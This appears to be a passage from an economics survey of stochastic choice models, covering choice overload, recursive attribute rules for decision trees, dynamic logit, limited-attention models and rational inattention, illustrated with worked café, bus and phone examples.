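The best-known evidence for choice overload is Iyengar and Lepper's 2000 study of jam displays, but later results are mixed. *Rational Choice Overload* (De Lara and Dean, 2024) cites failed replications and a 2010 meta-analysis that found an average effect of zero. A 2015 meta-analysis found a robust effect after accounting for factors such as the difficulty of the decision and people's uncertainty about their preferences. De Lara and Dean also note that many earlier tests were too weak to detect overload, and that a more powerful method found it where those tests did not.

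A violation of regularity can leave a person better or worse off. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, reserve the term "choice overload" for violations that leave the person worse off. They study people who make a shortlist and then apply the Luce rule to it. Suppose a customer prefers coffee to tea, with Luce values of 5 and 3. If she shortlists both from a two-drink menu but only coffee from a longer one, the probability that she chooses coffee rises from 0.625 to 1. This violates regularity but makes her better off. If instead she shortlists only coffee from the short menu, but both drinks from the longer one because it makes them harder to tell apart, the probability that she chooses tea rises from 0 to 0.375 and she is worse off.

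De Lara and Dean explain overload as the result of search. If every option takes the same effort to inspect and the person knows how good the options tend to be, a longer menu never makes the default more likely. It can do so if inspecting options becomes more tiring, or if the person has to learn how good they tend to be while searching. Someone who tries a few bad jams may conclude that the shop's jams are bad and leave before reaching a good one.

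An online experiment with 621 people tested this. Each option was a sum of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, and participants uncovered the options one at a time in a fixed order. They could always take a default amount instead. In most cases of overload, participants had started to search but stopped before they found anything better than the default. They were also more likely to take the default when the first better option came later in the order, and when the options they had seen suggested that the rest would be poor. The attribute rule cannot express the effect of order, because it treats a menu as a set and gives the same probabilities for any ordering of the options.

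## How does the model treat decisions made in several steps?

The attribute rule does not depend on the order of options on a menu, but Gul and colleagues extend it to decisions that people make one step at a time, such as choosing a restaurant and then a dish. They describe such a decision as a tree in which each branch is either a final outcome or another menu, and taking one branch rules out the others. If two branches can lead to the same outcome, they compete with each other, as two buses that differ only in colour do.

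### Several routes to the same drink

Suppose the café customer values coffee at 5, tea at 3 and juice at 2. She can buy coffee at the counter or sit at a table, where the waiter serves tea and juice. If we write each menu in braces, her decision tree is {coffee, {tea, juice}}. The café then opens a garden that serves only tea, and the tree becomes {coffee, {tea}, {tea, juice}}.

The garden and the tables overlap, because she can get tea at both. If we ignored this and applied the Luce rule to her first step, valuing each place at the total value of its drinks, the probability that she chooses the counter would fall from 5/10 to 5/13, or about 0.38, when the garden opens. Coffee would lose customers although the café has added no new drink. Trees often contain such duplicates, even when the drinks themselves have nothing in common.

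Gul and colleagues deal with this by adding an axiom called Consistency, which requires that postponing a choice from a set doesn't change the probability of choosing anything outside the set. Formally, for every menu *D*, the set {*D*}, whose only member is the option of choosing from *D* later, is a duplicate of *D*. The customer therefore takes coffee with probability 0.5 whether she picks from all three drinks at once or first decides between the counter and a table. Opening the garden doesn't change that probability, because the garden is a duplicate of tea, which she could already get at the tables.

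### The recursive attribute rule

Since a postponed menu is a duplicate of the options on it, it must have the same total intensity as they do. This gives the recursive attribute rule, under which the intensity of a subtree is the sum of the intensities of its branches:

$$\eta_x(D)=\sum_{b\in D}\eta_x(b)$$

The usual formula for the attribute rule then gives the probability of taking each branch. If each outcome has one attribute of its own, with intensity 1, a subtree's intensity for "tea" is the number of endpoints in it that give tea.

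In the café with the garden, she draws "tea" with probability 0.3. The garden and the tables each have tea with intensity 1, so she goes to the garden with probability 0.15 and to the tables with probability 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, where the 0.2 comes from juice. She still goes to the counter with probability 0.5.

Like the earlier characterisation, Theorem 4 identifies the rules by their axioms: a strongly rich choice rule for trees is a complete recursive attribute rule exactly when it obeys consistency and the two earlier axioms, weak independence and elimination of duplicates. Gul and colleagues also prove that every rich Luce rule has exactly one extension of this kind, so the customer's choices from ordinary menus determine her first step in every tree. The same is true of every strongly rich, complete attribute rule.

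Decision trees also provide the duplicates that the static theory has to assume. A door with only tea behind it is a duplicate of tea, and so is a door that leads only to another such door. We can keep adding doors, so every outcome of a rich Luce rule has infinitely many archetypes.

### When the shape of the tree matters

So far the rule covers only the first step. For later steps, Gul and colleagues assume the person is a consequentialist, meaning she chooses from each menu she reaches as she would if the decision had started there. To find the probability of an outcome, we multiply the probabilities along each path that leads to it and add the products.

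If a tree extends a Luce rule and every outcome appears in it once, its shape makes no difference. Write *V*(*D*) for the total value of the outcomes in *D*. If *s* is on a menu *B* that she reaches from *D* in one step, then

$$\frac{V(B)}{V(D)}\cdot\frac{v(s)}{V(B)}=\frac{v(s)}{V(D)}$$

and in longer trees the intermediate totals cancel in the same way. Without the garden, for example, the customer goes to a table with probability 0.5 and orders tea there with probability 0.6, so she ends up with tea with probability 0.3, as she would with a single menu.

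Gul and colleagues prove that, among strongly rich, complete recursive attribute rules, only the extensions of rich Luce rules have this property. It fails for Debreu's traveller, for whom "bus" has value 3 and "train" value 2. From a menu of a red bus, a blue bus and a train, she takes the train with probability 0.4. Now suppose she first decides whether to take the red bus, and chooses between the other two only if she rejects it. She takes the red bus with probability 0.3, because it gets half of the bus share. If she rejects it, which happens with probability 0.7, the blue bus gets the whole bus share. She then takes the train with probability 0.4, so the train's overall probability is only 0.28.

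The shape of the tree also affects choice probabilities when an outcome appears more than once. In the café with the garden, the customer gets tea with probability 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.36. The extra route to tea raises its probability by 0.06 and lowers that of juice by the same amount.

### Removing a chance to choose *s*

An extra route to an outcome can also make it less likely. Gul and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, *s* and *t*. Suppose both have value 1 and nothing in common, and the tree is

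$$\{s,t,\{s,t,\{s,t\}\}\}$$

The person can take *s* or *t* at once, or wait. If she waits, she has the same three possibilities at the second step, and at the third she must take *s* or *t*. By symmetry she ends up with each half the time, but it helps to see how:

1. At the first step, each outcome appears once immediately and twice behind the option to wait. She takes *s* with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, takes *t* with probability 1/6, and waits with probability 2/3.
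2. At the second step, each outcome appears once immediately and once later. She takes *s* with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, takes *t* with probability 1/4, and waits with probability 1/2.
3. At the third step, she takes each outcome with probability 1/2.

The overall probability of *s* is therefore

$$\frac16+\frac23\left(\frac14+\frac12\cdot\frac12\right)=\frac12$$

Now remove *s* from the last menu, so that the tree is {*s*, *t*, {*s*, *t*, {*t*}}}:

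1. At the first step, *s* appears twice in the tree and *t* three times. She takes *s* with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and *t* with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. She waits with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12.
2. At the second step, *s* is available only immediately, so it gets its whole share and she takes it with probability 1/2. She takes *t* with probability 1/4 and waits with probability 1/4.
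3. At the third step, she can only take *t*.

The overall probability of *s* is now

$$\frac14+\frac7{12}\cdot\frac12=\frac{13}{24}\approx0.54$$

Removing a chance to choose *s* makes her more likely to end up with it. She is less inclined to put *s* off, so the probability that she takes it at the first step rises by 1/12. If she waits, she ends up with *s* half the time in both trees, so the net gain is half of 1/12, or 1/24.

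### Does she remember what she wanted?

This example depends on consequentialism. Suppose instead that the person draws "*s*" or "*t*" once, at the start, and sticks with it until she gets it. At the first step she behaves as above, because under the recursive attribute rule she draws one attribute and then chooses among the branches that have it. But she now ends up with *s* half the time in both trees, and in any other tree whose only outcomes are *s* and *t*.

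A simpler tree, {*s*, {*s*, *t*}}, would separate the two assumptions. Under both, she takes *s* immediately with probability 1/4 and otherwise waits. After waiting, she takes *t* half the time if she is a consequentialist. If she sticks with her first draw, she takes *t* two thirds of the time after waiting, because she always waits when that draw favours *t* but only half the time when it favours *s*.

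Sticking with a draw is a simple case of the theory in *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019), where a person's utilities change randomly over time but may be correlated from one period to the next. Her behaviour can then seem to depend on her past choices because those choices reveal what she currently likes. Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, worked out how to test such a model on records of the same people over time, without restricting how tastes are correlated. In their application, the model could explain the population's behaviour where a model of fixed utilities failed. Past choices may also change tastes, a possibility that *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) models and dynamic random utility rules out.

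Gul and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there was little evidence on random choice in several steps and that consequentialism might prove too restrictive. They saw no difficulty in principle with adding a role for history.

Experiments on shopping procedures come close to testing the assumption. Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload*, asked 111 people to pick one of 16 gambles that paid $25 with different probabilities, from roughly 80% for the best to 35% for the worst. People found the best gamble 23% of the time when they saw all 16 at once, 25% when they saw four at a time and carried their favourite into the next round, and 36% when they picked a favourite from each of four separate groups and then chose among those four.

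Besedeš and colleagues attribute the poor result of the second procedure to inertia, the tendency to keep an option because one has already picked it. Inertia would contradict consequentialism, but it isn't needed to explain the three averages. Suppose a person follows the Luce rule in every round, with no memory of earlier rounds, and the best gamble is worth 4.5 times as much to her as each of the others. She would end up choosing it 23%, 26% and 36% of the time. Evidence for inertia therefore has to come from choices in individual rounds, where Besedeš and colleagues do report a significant effect.

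In *Does the Procedure Matter?* (Lin, 2021), 155 people, mostly students at the University of York, chose from sets of 24 lotteries in seven ways. In one, they saw all 24 on a single page. In the other six, they picked a favourite from each of 2 to 12 pages and then chose among the favourites. More pages made choices noisier and, on average, less risk-averse.

Neither study tests whether the shape of a decision tree matters in the way Gul and colleagues' theory predicts. Taking a branch rules out the other branches, but picking a favourite from one page leaves the options on the other pages available. A good option also has to be chosen twice, so even a Luce chooser with no memory would choose differently under different procedures. A direct test would need trees like {*s*, {*s*, *t*}}, with a record of what people do after they wait.

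### Patience and the effort of choosing

The recursive attribute rule has no place for time or for the effort of making another decision. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, include both. In their model, each action gives an outcome *z* now and a menu *A* in the next period, and the person chooses among actions by the Luce rule. The value *W* of an action satisfies

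$$\log W(z,A)=v(z)+\delta\Big[\log\sum_{a\in A}W(a)-\kappa\log|A|\Big]$$

Here *v*(*z*) is the utility of the outcome, |*A*| is the number of options on the menu, *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures patience, and *κ* measures choice aversion. With *κ* = 0, the model is discounted logit, which is standard in empirical work, and the person always prefers a longer menu. With *κ* = 1, she wants to add an option only if she would choose it more often than the average option on the enlarged menu.

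Fudenberg and Strzalecki illustrate this with a student who can start work now and stay in one job, or go to college and later choose between two jobs. Suppose college is as pleasant as working and all three jobs are equally good. A very patient student goes to college with probability 2/3 if *κ* = 0, 1/2 if *κ* = 1 and 1/3 if *κ* = 2. The recursive attribute rule also gives 2/3 if the three jobs have nothing in common. But if the two graduate jobs are duplicates and share nothing with the third, it gives 1/2, while discounted logit still gives 2/3.

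The two models also make different predictions for the trees with *s* and *t*. For a very patient person with *κ* = 0, every copy of an outcome counts in full in dynamic logit. Removing the last chance to choose *s* leaves two copies of *s* and three of *t*, so the probability of *s* falls from 1/2 to 2/5. Raising *κ* makes the fall smaller but never produces a rise.

When *δ* is 0.9, odds of 3 to 1 between two outcomes received at once shrink to about 1.5 to 1 if the person has to wait ten periods for her choice. Choice aversion affects when she wants to decide. She prefers to choose early if *κ* = 0 and to put the choice off if *κ* is 1 or more. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how common these preferences are. Like Gul and colleagues, they assume that past choices affect only which options remain.

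Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model seems better suited to a decision that unfolds over years, and the recursive attribute rule to one in which several branches lead to similar outcomes. Road networks raise both issues, since drivers must decide again at each junction and routes share streets. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) applies Fudenberg and Strzalecki's idea to these networks and predicts that drivers become less likely to take the lowest-cost routes as the number of options grows.

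### Trees in the mind

Gul and colleagues end by suggesting that a tree may also describe how someone perceives a menu, even if she makes only one visible choice. The final probabilities can then violate regularity, meaning that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a shopper is equally likely to choose either of two phones, *s* and *t*, when only those two are on offer. The shop adds a poor phone *r*, worth a tenth as much as each of the others, and this draws her attention to *s*. She now thinks of the choice as {*r*, *s*, {*s*, *t*}}, so she can take *r*, take *s* straight away, or go on to compare *s* with *t*. She takes *s* straight away with probability 0.24. With probability 0.71 she goes on to the comparison, and then she picks *s* half the time. The overall probability of *s* rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, as in the attraction effect.

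This again depends on her forgetting the first draw. If she stuck with it, she would choose *s* with probability 1/2.1, or about 0.48, and regularity would hold.

By adding more steps at which the shopper can take *s* or keep thinking, we can bring the probability of choosing *s* as close to 1 as we like. An analyst who sees only the final purchase could therefore explain almost any shift towards *s* by assuming a suitable tree. To test the idea, we would need a theory of which trees people perceive, or a record of what they looked at before they chose.

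## How does limited attention make choice random?

A person with fixed preferences can choose differently from the same menu if her attention varies. A customer who always prefers coffee to tea will order tea on the mornings when she overlooks the coffee. In some models, people attend to only some features of the options, and in others they overlook some of the options. In a third group, people see every option but must decide how much effort to put into finding out what each is worth. These models make different predictions about what happens when a shop adds a copy of a product, and about whether a longer menu makes people more likely to leave without buying.

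### Attention to attributes

The attribute rule, under which a person draws an attribute and then an option that has it, seems to describe attention. On some mornings the traveller thinks of "bus" and considers only buses, and on others she thinks only of the train. Gul and colleagues discuss Debreu's example in these terms, writing that options with shared attributes "compete more for the decision maker's attention".

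The theorems derive attribute values from choice probabilities without assuming or proving that limited attention makes choice random. If "bus" has value 3 and "train" has value 2, the traveller may think of buses more often, or she may consider every option and want a bus more often.

If the first step is attention, the second need not be random. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who notices one aspect, with a probability proportional to its salience. She ignores every option that lacks it and picks the best of the rest by a fixed preference. This fits Savage's child, who thinks of bicycles half the time and of the pony the other half, and always takes the bicycle with the bell over the plain one. Explaining the choices of Debreu's traveller still requires a random second step, because she has no favourite colour.

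Basu Mallik and colleagues put attention to attributes into the model itself. Each attribute *x* ranks the options and has an attention probability *γ*ₓ. The person attends to each attribute independently, so these probabilities needn't add up to one. In their multiplicative rule every *γ*ₓ is above 1/2, and on a menu *A* with *n* options, where *n* is at least 2,

$$p(a,A)=\prod_{x:\ a\text{ is best}}\gamma_x\ \prod_{x:\ a\text{ is not best}}\frac{1-\gamma_x}{n-1}$$

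Whatever probability is left over goes to the default option, which is to choose nothing.

Suppose a shopper compares three phones by their screens, with attention 0.6, and their batteries, with attention 0.9. Phone *r* has the best screen and the second-best battery, *s* has the best battery and the second-best screen, and *t* is last on both. She buys *r* with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, *s* with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and *t* with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. She leaves without a phone with probability 0.78.

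This is the same as picking a favourite separately for each attribute and buying only if all the picks agree. The picks agree less often when there are more attributes. Even a phone that is best on all ten attributes, each with attention 0.9, sells with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Basu Mallik and colleagues explain this by the mental load of going through every attribute.

However, more attention can make the shopper less likely to buy. If she attended fully to both screen and battery, she would never buy any of the three phones, because none is best on both. So the rule describes conflict between attributes at least as much as inattention.

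Their additive rule instead averages over attributes and gives points for every rank. With *n* options, the best on an attribute gets *n* points, the next *n* − 1, and so on down to 1. An option's probability is its share of the points on each attribute, multiplied by the attention to that attribute and averaged over attributes. The same shopper now buys *r* with probability 0.3, *s* with 0.325 and *t* with 0.125, and leaves with probability 0.25.

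Under this rule, a decoy can reverse the order of two options without raising the probability of the one it favours. With only *r* and *s* on offer, the probabilities are 0.35 for *r* and 0.40 for *s*. Suppose the shop adds a phone that is worse than *r* on both attributes but has a better screen than *s*. The probabilities become 0.30 for *r* and 0.275 for *s*. Phone *r* is now more likely to be chosen than *s*, although its own probability has fallen, whereas the share of the first Panasonic microwave rose.

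The additive rule can violate regularity on longer menus. With only one attribute, the worst of three options gets 1 point out of 6. If an even worse option is added, the original option gets 2 points out of 10, so its probability rises from 1/6 to 1/5.

### Overlooking options

The consideration set contains the options in a menu that a person notices or takes seriously. In the model that Manzini and Mariotti (2014) present in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, she notices each option *a* independently with a fixed probability *γ*(*a*) and picks the best of those she notices. She chooses *a* if she notices it and notices nothing better:

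$$p(a,A)=\gamma(a)\prod_{b\in A,\ b\succ a}\big(1-\gamma(b)\big)$$

Here *b* ≻ *a* means that she prefers *b* to *a*. If she notices nothing, she takes the default.

Suppose a café customer prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, and notices each with probability 1/2. She orders coffee whenever she notices it, tea if she notices it but not the coffee, and juice if it is all she notices:

| Menu | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Default |
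|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Without juice | 1/2 | 1/4 | – | 1/4 |
| Without tea | 1/2 | – | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Without coffee | – | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Removing juice, the worst drink, does not change the probabilities of choosing coffee and tea. Removing coffee, the best, doubles the probabilities of choosing tea and juice. The Luce rule can't produce the first result, since under that rule removing any option with a positive value raises the probabilities of all the others.

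The odds between two options aren't constant either. The odds of coffee against juice are 4 to 1 on the full menu and 2 to 1 without tea, because she sometimes chooses tea when she would otherwise have chosen juice, but never when she would have chosen coffee. The odds between two options change only when the café adds or removes something that she ranks between them.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that no other rule has this pattern, in which removing one option of a pair affects the other but not vice versa, and by the same factor on every menu. An analyst can therefore recover the ranking from choices, because the better option of a pair is the one whose removal helps the other. The default reveals how much attention each option gets. In their 2012 working paper, Manzini and Mariotti give the formula

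$$\gamma(a)=1-\sqrt{\frac{p(\text{default},\{a,b\})\;p(\text{default},\{a,c\})}{p(\text{default},\{b,c\})}}$$

In the café, the customer takes the default from every pair with probability 1/4, so the square root is 1/2 and *γ*(*a*) is 1/2.

The order of the choice probabilities, however, does not reliably show what she prefers. Suppose she notices coffee with probability 0.4, tea with 0.6 and juice with 0.9. If tea is the only alternative, she chooses coffee with probability 0.4, but if juice replaced coffee, she would choose juice with probability 0.36. If the only alternative is a lemonade that she likes less than juice, the probabilities are 0.4 for coffee and 0.9 for juice. So she has no stochastic preference between coffee and juice, although she always prefers coffee.

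Her choices can even form a cycle. Suppose she notices coffee with probability 4/9, tea with probability 1/2 and juice with probability 9/10. When offered two drinks at a time, she chooses coffee more often than tea, tea more often than juice, and juice more often than coffee. This happens because she is more likely to notice the drinks she likes less.

### A second chance to notice a bus

Manzini and Mariotti use Debreu's buses to argue against elimination of duplicates, one of the two axioms behind the attribute rule. Suppose a traveller notices the train and each bus with probability 1/2, and when she wants a bus, picks at random among those she notices. If she prefers the train, she takes it with probability 1/2 however many buses there are, as the axiom requires.

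If she prefers buses, she takes the train only when she notices it and overlooks every bus. The probability of this is 1/4 with one bus, 1/8 with two and 1/16 with three. The buses are duplicates by Gul and colleagues' definition, because replacing a red bus with a blue one doesn't change the train's probability. But adding a second bus halves that probability. It also raises the odds of a particular bus against the train from 2:1 to 3:1, whereas Debreu expected these odds to fall.

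The argument works well for a shop that puts the same product on two shelves. It is weaker for buses at a station, because the model assumes that a traveller notices each option independently, and noticing the red bus also reminds her that buses are an option. Manzini and Mariotti defend independence with a 2010 study of household purchases, in which Erjen van Nierop and co-authors found at most weak correlations between brands' chances of being in the consideration set. Independence is harder to defend for copies of one product than for the rival brands in that study.

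The model would be untestable if the attention probabilities could vary freely from menu to menu. Manzini and Mariotti show that it could then fit any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the ranking of the options.

Inferring preferences from the model also depends on the default. If a customer who notices nothing must look again until she notices something, an analyst who sees her choose coffee over tea 60% of the time can't tell which she prefers. She might prefer coffee and notice coffee with probability 1/2 and tea with probability 2/3, or prefer tea and notice tea with probability 1/3 and coffee with probability 3/4.

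### Options that draw attention to each other

Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, drop the assumption of independence. They give each set *T* of options, including the empty set, a weight *w*(*T*). The probability that *T* is the consideration set on the menu *A* is its share of the total weight of all sets that the menu allows:

$$\mu(T\mid A)=\frac{w(T)}{\sum_{T'\subseteq A}w(T')}$$

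This is the Luce rule applied to sets, and Cattaneo and colleagues call it logit attention. Brady and Rehbeck describe *T* as the set of options that happen to be available, such as the products in stock, but the formula works equally well if *T* is the set of options a person notices.

The café example is the special case in which all weights are equal. The three drinks form eight possible sets, counting the empty one. Coffee is the best drink in four of them, tea in two and juice in one, so their probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

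When the weights are unequal, adding one option can draw attention to another. Suppose the café puts up a sign that people tend to miss if it lists only one drink. The empty set, coffee alone and tea alone each have weight 1, and coffee and tea together have weight 4. When coffee is the only drink, the customer orders it with probability 1/2. When the café adds tea, which she likes less, the probability that she orders coffee rises to 5/7. This violates regularity, so logit attention is not in general a random utility rule.

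### What a breach of regularity reveals

Both of these models commit to a formula for attention, which nobody observes directly. Cattaneo and colleagues ask what we can learn from choices without one. Their random attention model keeps the fixed preference and imposes a single condition on attention, called monotonic attention. If option *b* is not in the set *T*, then

$$\mu(T\mid A)\le\mu(T\mid A\setminus\{b\})$$

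Removing an option outside a consideration set can't make that set less likely. The idea is that consideration sets compete for attention, and removing the option eliminates every competing set that contains it. The condition resembles regularity, but it concerns what people consider rather than what they choose.

It allows breaches of regularity because it doesn't limit how often people consider sets that include a newly added option. In an example from Cattaneo and colleagues, adapted to the café, a customer prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice. When all three are on offer, she considers all of them with probability 2/3, only tea and juice with probability 1/6, and only juice with probability 1/6. When only two drinks are on offer, she considers both half the time and only the one she likes less otherwise. She therefore chooses coffee with probability 1/2 from either pair that includes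 it and 2/3 from the full menu.

Such a breach reveals a preference. Suppose an analyst sees only that removing juice lowers the probability of coffee from 2/3 to 1/2:

1. Divide the occasions on which she chooses coffee from the full menu into those when she considers juice and those when she doesn't.
2. The sets without juice are still possible after its removal, and by monotonic attention they become no less likely. Coffee is still the best drink in each of them that led her to choose it, so these occasions have a total probability of at most 1/2.
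3. The remaining occasions have a probability of at least 1/6. On these she considered juice and chose coffee, so she prefers coffee.

The same argument applies to the microwaves. If all participants shared one ranking and differed only in attention, the first Panasonic's gain implies that they preferred it to the second. An analyst could infer this without knowing anything about the products.

More specific models allow more inferences about preferences, but those inferences can be wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues describe an online shopper who prefers product *c* to *a* and *a* to *b*, and uses several devices and two search engines. Half of her searches are on a tablet that shows only the first two available products in the list *b*, *a*, *c*. She chooses *a* 50% of the time when all three are available but only 15% of the time without *b*, because *c* then moves up onto the screen. Logit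 attention can fit all her choice frequencies exactly, but it implies that *c*, her favourite, is the worst of the three. The random attention model implies only that she prefers *a* to *b*, which is true.

If choices never violate regularity, we can't infer anything about preferences from them under the random attention model. The person may have considered only the option she chose. In that case, the probability that she considers only a given option equals the probability that she chooses it, and regularity guarantees that attention is monotonic. This applies to every attribute rule. Debreu's traveller may prefer the train and often overlook it, or prefer buses and often overlook them, and we can't tell which from the attribute values.

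The model does rule out some behaviour. Suppose someone always chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. Then there must be at least one option she never chooses from the full menu. She would choose her least-preferred option from that menu only when she considered nothing else. If she sometimes did so, monotonic attention implies that she would also sometimes consider that option alone, and so choose it, in each pair that contains it. But she never chooses it in one of those pairs. In general, choices fit the model if and only if the preferences revealed by breaches of regularity don't form a cycle.

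Monotonic attention can fail, though it seems a mild assumption. A poster for an expensive phone may bring people into a shop where they look only at the cheap ones. Removing the expensive phone would then make them less likely to consider the cheap ones. Monotonic attention also does not imply the common idea that each option gets less attention as the menu grows. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), people notice some options and reach others by association, so attention is monotonic but a longer menu can increase the attention an option gets.

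### Attention at a cost

In models of rational inattention, a person sees every option but doesn't know what each is worth. She starts with beliefs about the payoffs and can learn more before she chooses. The cost of learning is proportional to the expected reduction in her uncertainty, as measured by entropy. If she learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, this cost is roughly the expected cost of the questions she needs. She decides how much to learn and what to learn about.

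Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, prove that when the true payoffs are *v*, she chooses option *a* with probability

$$p(a\mid v)=\frac{P_a\,e^{v_a/\lambda}}{\sum_{b\in A}P_b\,e^{v_b/\lambda}}$$

where *λ* is the cost of a unit of information and *P*ₐ is the average probability of choosing *a* over all the payoffs she thinks possible. The averages are part of her best plan, so they depend on her beliefs and on *λ*. If she can't tell the options apart in advance, all the averages are equal and the formula reduces to the Luce rule. If *λ* is close to zero, she nearly always picks the option with the highest payoff.

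Suppose a traveller knows that the train is worth 1/2 to her. The bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and she thinks each is equally likely. With *λ* = 0.4, she takes the bus with probability 0.78 if it is fast and 0.22 if it is slow, so on average she takes the bus and the train equally often. She makes mistakes because avoiding them all would take too much research.

Adding a bus of another colour that she knows to be exactly as fast as the first gives her nothing new to learn and no better outcome. The two buses therefore share the old bus's probability, and the train's probability stays the same. Matějka and McKay prove this for all exact duplicates, which they define as options that the person knows in advance to have the same payoff. The split between the two buses is arbitrary, since she gains nothing by favouring either.

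Unlike an exact duplicate, a second bus that only resembles the first makes her take the train less often. If information were free and the two buses' speeds were independent, she would take the train only when both buses were slow, which happens a quarter of the time. If the buses were always equally fast, she would take it half the time. The more closely the buses' speeds move together, the less adding a second bus reduces how often she takes the train.

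### When a new option makes learning worthwhile

Rational inattention can also violate regularity. In an example adapted from Matějka and McKay, an investor thinks a downturn has probability 0.8 and a boom 0.2. A bond pays 1/2 in either case, and a share pays 1 in a boom and nothing in a downturn. With *λ* = 1, she does no research and always buys the bond, so the probability that she buys the share is zero.

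Then a broker offers her a bet that pays 5 in a downturn and loses 5 in a boom. With this much at stake, she finds it worth learning which is coming. She takes the bet if she expects a downturn and buys the share if she expects a boom, since she now knows enough to prefer the share to the bond. The probability that she buys the share rises from zero to about 0.2.

The share gains because the bet makes the investor better informed. In the café with the sign, coffee gained because tea made the customer more likely to notice the coffee. The difference matters to someone who wants to sell more shares, because making the share more visible would not have helped if the investor already knew it was there.

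### Options that people never consider

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, show that a rationally inattentive person typically ignores many of the options. If she thinks the payoffs are *v* with probability *q*(*v*), her plan is optimal exactly when it follows Matějka and McKay's formula and every option *a* satisfies

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\frac{e^{v_a/\lambda}}{\sum_{b\in A}P_b\,e^{v_b/\lambda}}\le 1$$

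with equality for every option that she sometimes chooses. The left-hand side compares *a* with what she already chooses, state by state, and averages the results. If it is below 1, she never chooses *a*, even in states where *a* is the best option.

Suppose exactly one of three phones is good, and a shopper thinks their chances of being the good one are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose also that *e*^(*v*/*λ*) is three times as large for a good phone as for a bad one. Her best plan is to ignore the third phone and buy the first with probability 0.61 and the second with probability 0.39, on average. Whichever she buys, it is the good one with probability 0.675. If that probability were lower for one of the two phones, she could do better by choosing that phone less often.

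In this setting, the shopper considers a phone only if its chance of being the good one is above a cutoff, which is 0.225 with these numbers. The cutoff falls when information is easier to acquire, and she starts to consider the third phone once *e*^(*v*/*λ*) is more than eight times as large for a good phone as for a bad one.

In other settings, whether she considers an option depends on how the other options' payoffs are related. Take the traveller with a train worth 1/2 and two buses, each of which is fast half the time, and again let *λ* = 0.4. If the buses' speeds are independent, she sometimes takes the train. Now suppose the train is the same and each bus is still fast half the time, but exactly one bus is fast 70% of the time, both are fast 15% and both are slow 15%. The left-hand side for the train is then about 0.94, so she never takes it, although it is the best option when both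 buses are slow. She does better by concentrating on which bus is fast.

In Manzini and Mariotti's model, the consideration set varies from one occasion to the next, and the person always picks the best option in it. In the model of Caplin and colleagues, the set stays the same unless her beliefs or the cost of information change, and her choice is random because what she learns about the options she considers varies.

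### Copies, regularity and the default

| Model | Effect of an exact copy | Regularity among the options | Default on a longer menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute rule | Takes only from options that share its attributes | Holds | Never more likely |
| Multiplicative attribute attention | Ties are not allowed | Holds | Can be more likely |
| Additive attribute attention | Ties are not allowed | Can fail | Equally likely |
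| Independent attention to options | Also takes from options that the person likes less | Holds | Less likely |
| Logit attention | Depends on the weights | Can fail | Less likely |
| Random attention model | Depends on the attention rule | Can fail | Never more likely |
| Rational inattention | Takes only from the original | Can fail | Can be more likely |

The effect of adding a copy of an option depends on what the person knows about it. A rationally inattentive traveller knows before she starts to learn that two buses are equally fast, so the second is useless to her. A traveller who may overlook a bus benefits from the second because it gives her another chance to notice one. A real copy can be a known duplicate and also make the option easier to notice, so an experiment that adds a copy in plain view would not show what happens when people have to find it.

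The default separates the models more clearly. In a 2017 version of their paper, Cattaneo and colleagues add a default, leaving with nothing, that the person takes when her consideration set is empty. Her consideration set can be empty on any menu, so monotonic attention implies that removing an option never makes an empty set less likely. Adding options therefore never makes her more likely to take the default, though it can make her more likely to choose a product already on the menu. Monotonic attention can explain this attraction effect, but not choice overload.

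The multiplicative rule easily produces choice overload. The shopper who compares phones on screen and battery leaves with nothing 46% of the time if only *r* is on offer, 58% if *s* is added and 78% with all three phones. As the menu grows, each phone's probability of being chosen falls but the default's rises, so regularity holds only for the phones. Under the additive rule, the default's probability is one minus the average attention to the attributes, or 0.25 in this example, whatever is on the menu.

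For a rationally inattentive person, the default is just another option with a payoff. Suppose an investor can keep her cash, which is the default, or buy a fund that gains 1 in a downturn and loses 1 in a boom. The probability of a downturn is 0.8. With *λ* = 1, she does no research and always buys the fund. If the broker also offers a bet that gains 5 in a downturn and loses 5 in a boom, she finds out which is coming, takes the bet in a downturn and keeps her cash in a boom. Adding the bet raises the probability that she chooses the default from zero to about 0.2.

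Most of the overload in De Lara and Dean's experiment came from participants who had seen some of the options and turned them down. A model in which people take the default only when they notice none of the options does not describe this behaviour.

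## Can data tell limited attention from changing tastes?

Choice frequencies alone often cannot distinguish limited attention from changing tastes. A customer who goes without coffee on four mornings out of ten may have overlooked it or may not have wanted it, and a complete record of her choices from every menu can fit both explanations equally well. To separate the two, researchers look for choices that stable tastes could not produce, price changes that affect attention, or records of what people looked at. Some run experiments that make the options harder to examine. All of these methods rely on assumptions about attention or tastes that choice data cannot fully test.

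### Two customers with the same choices

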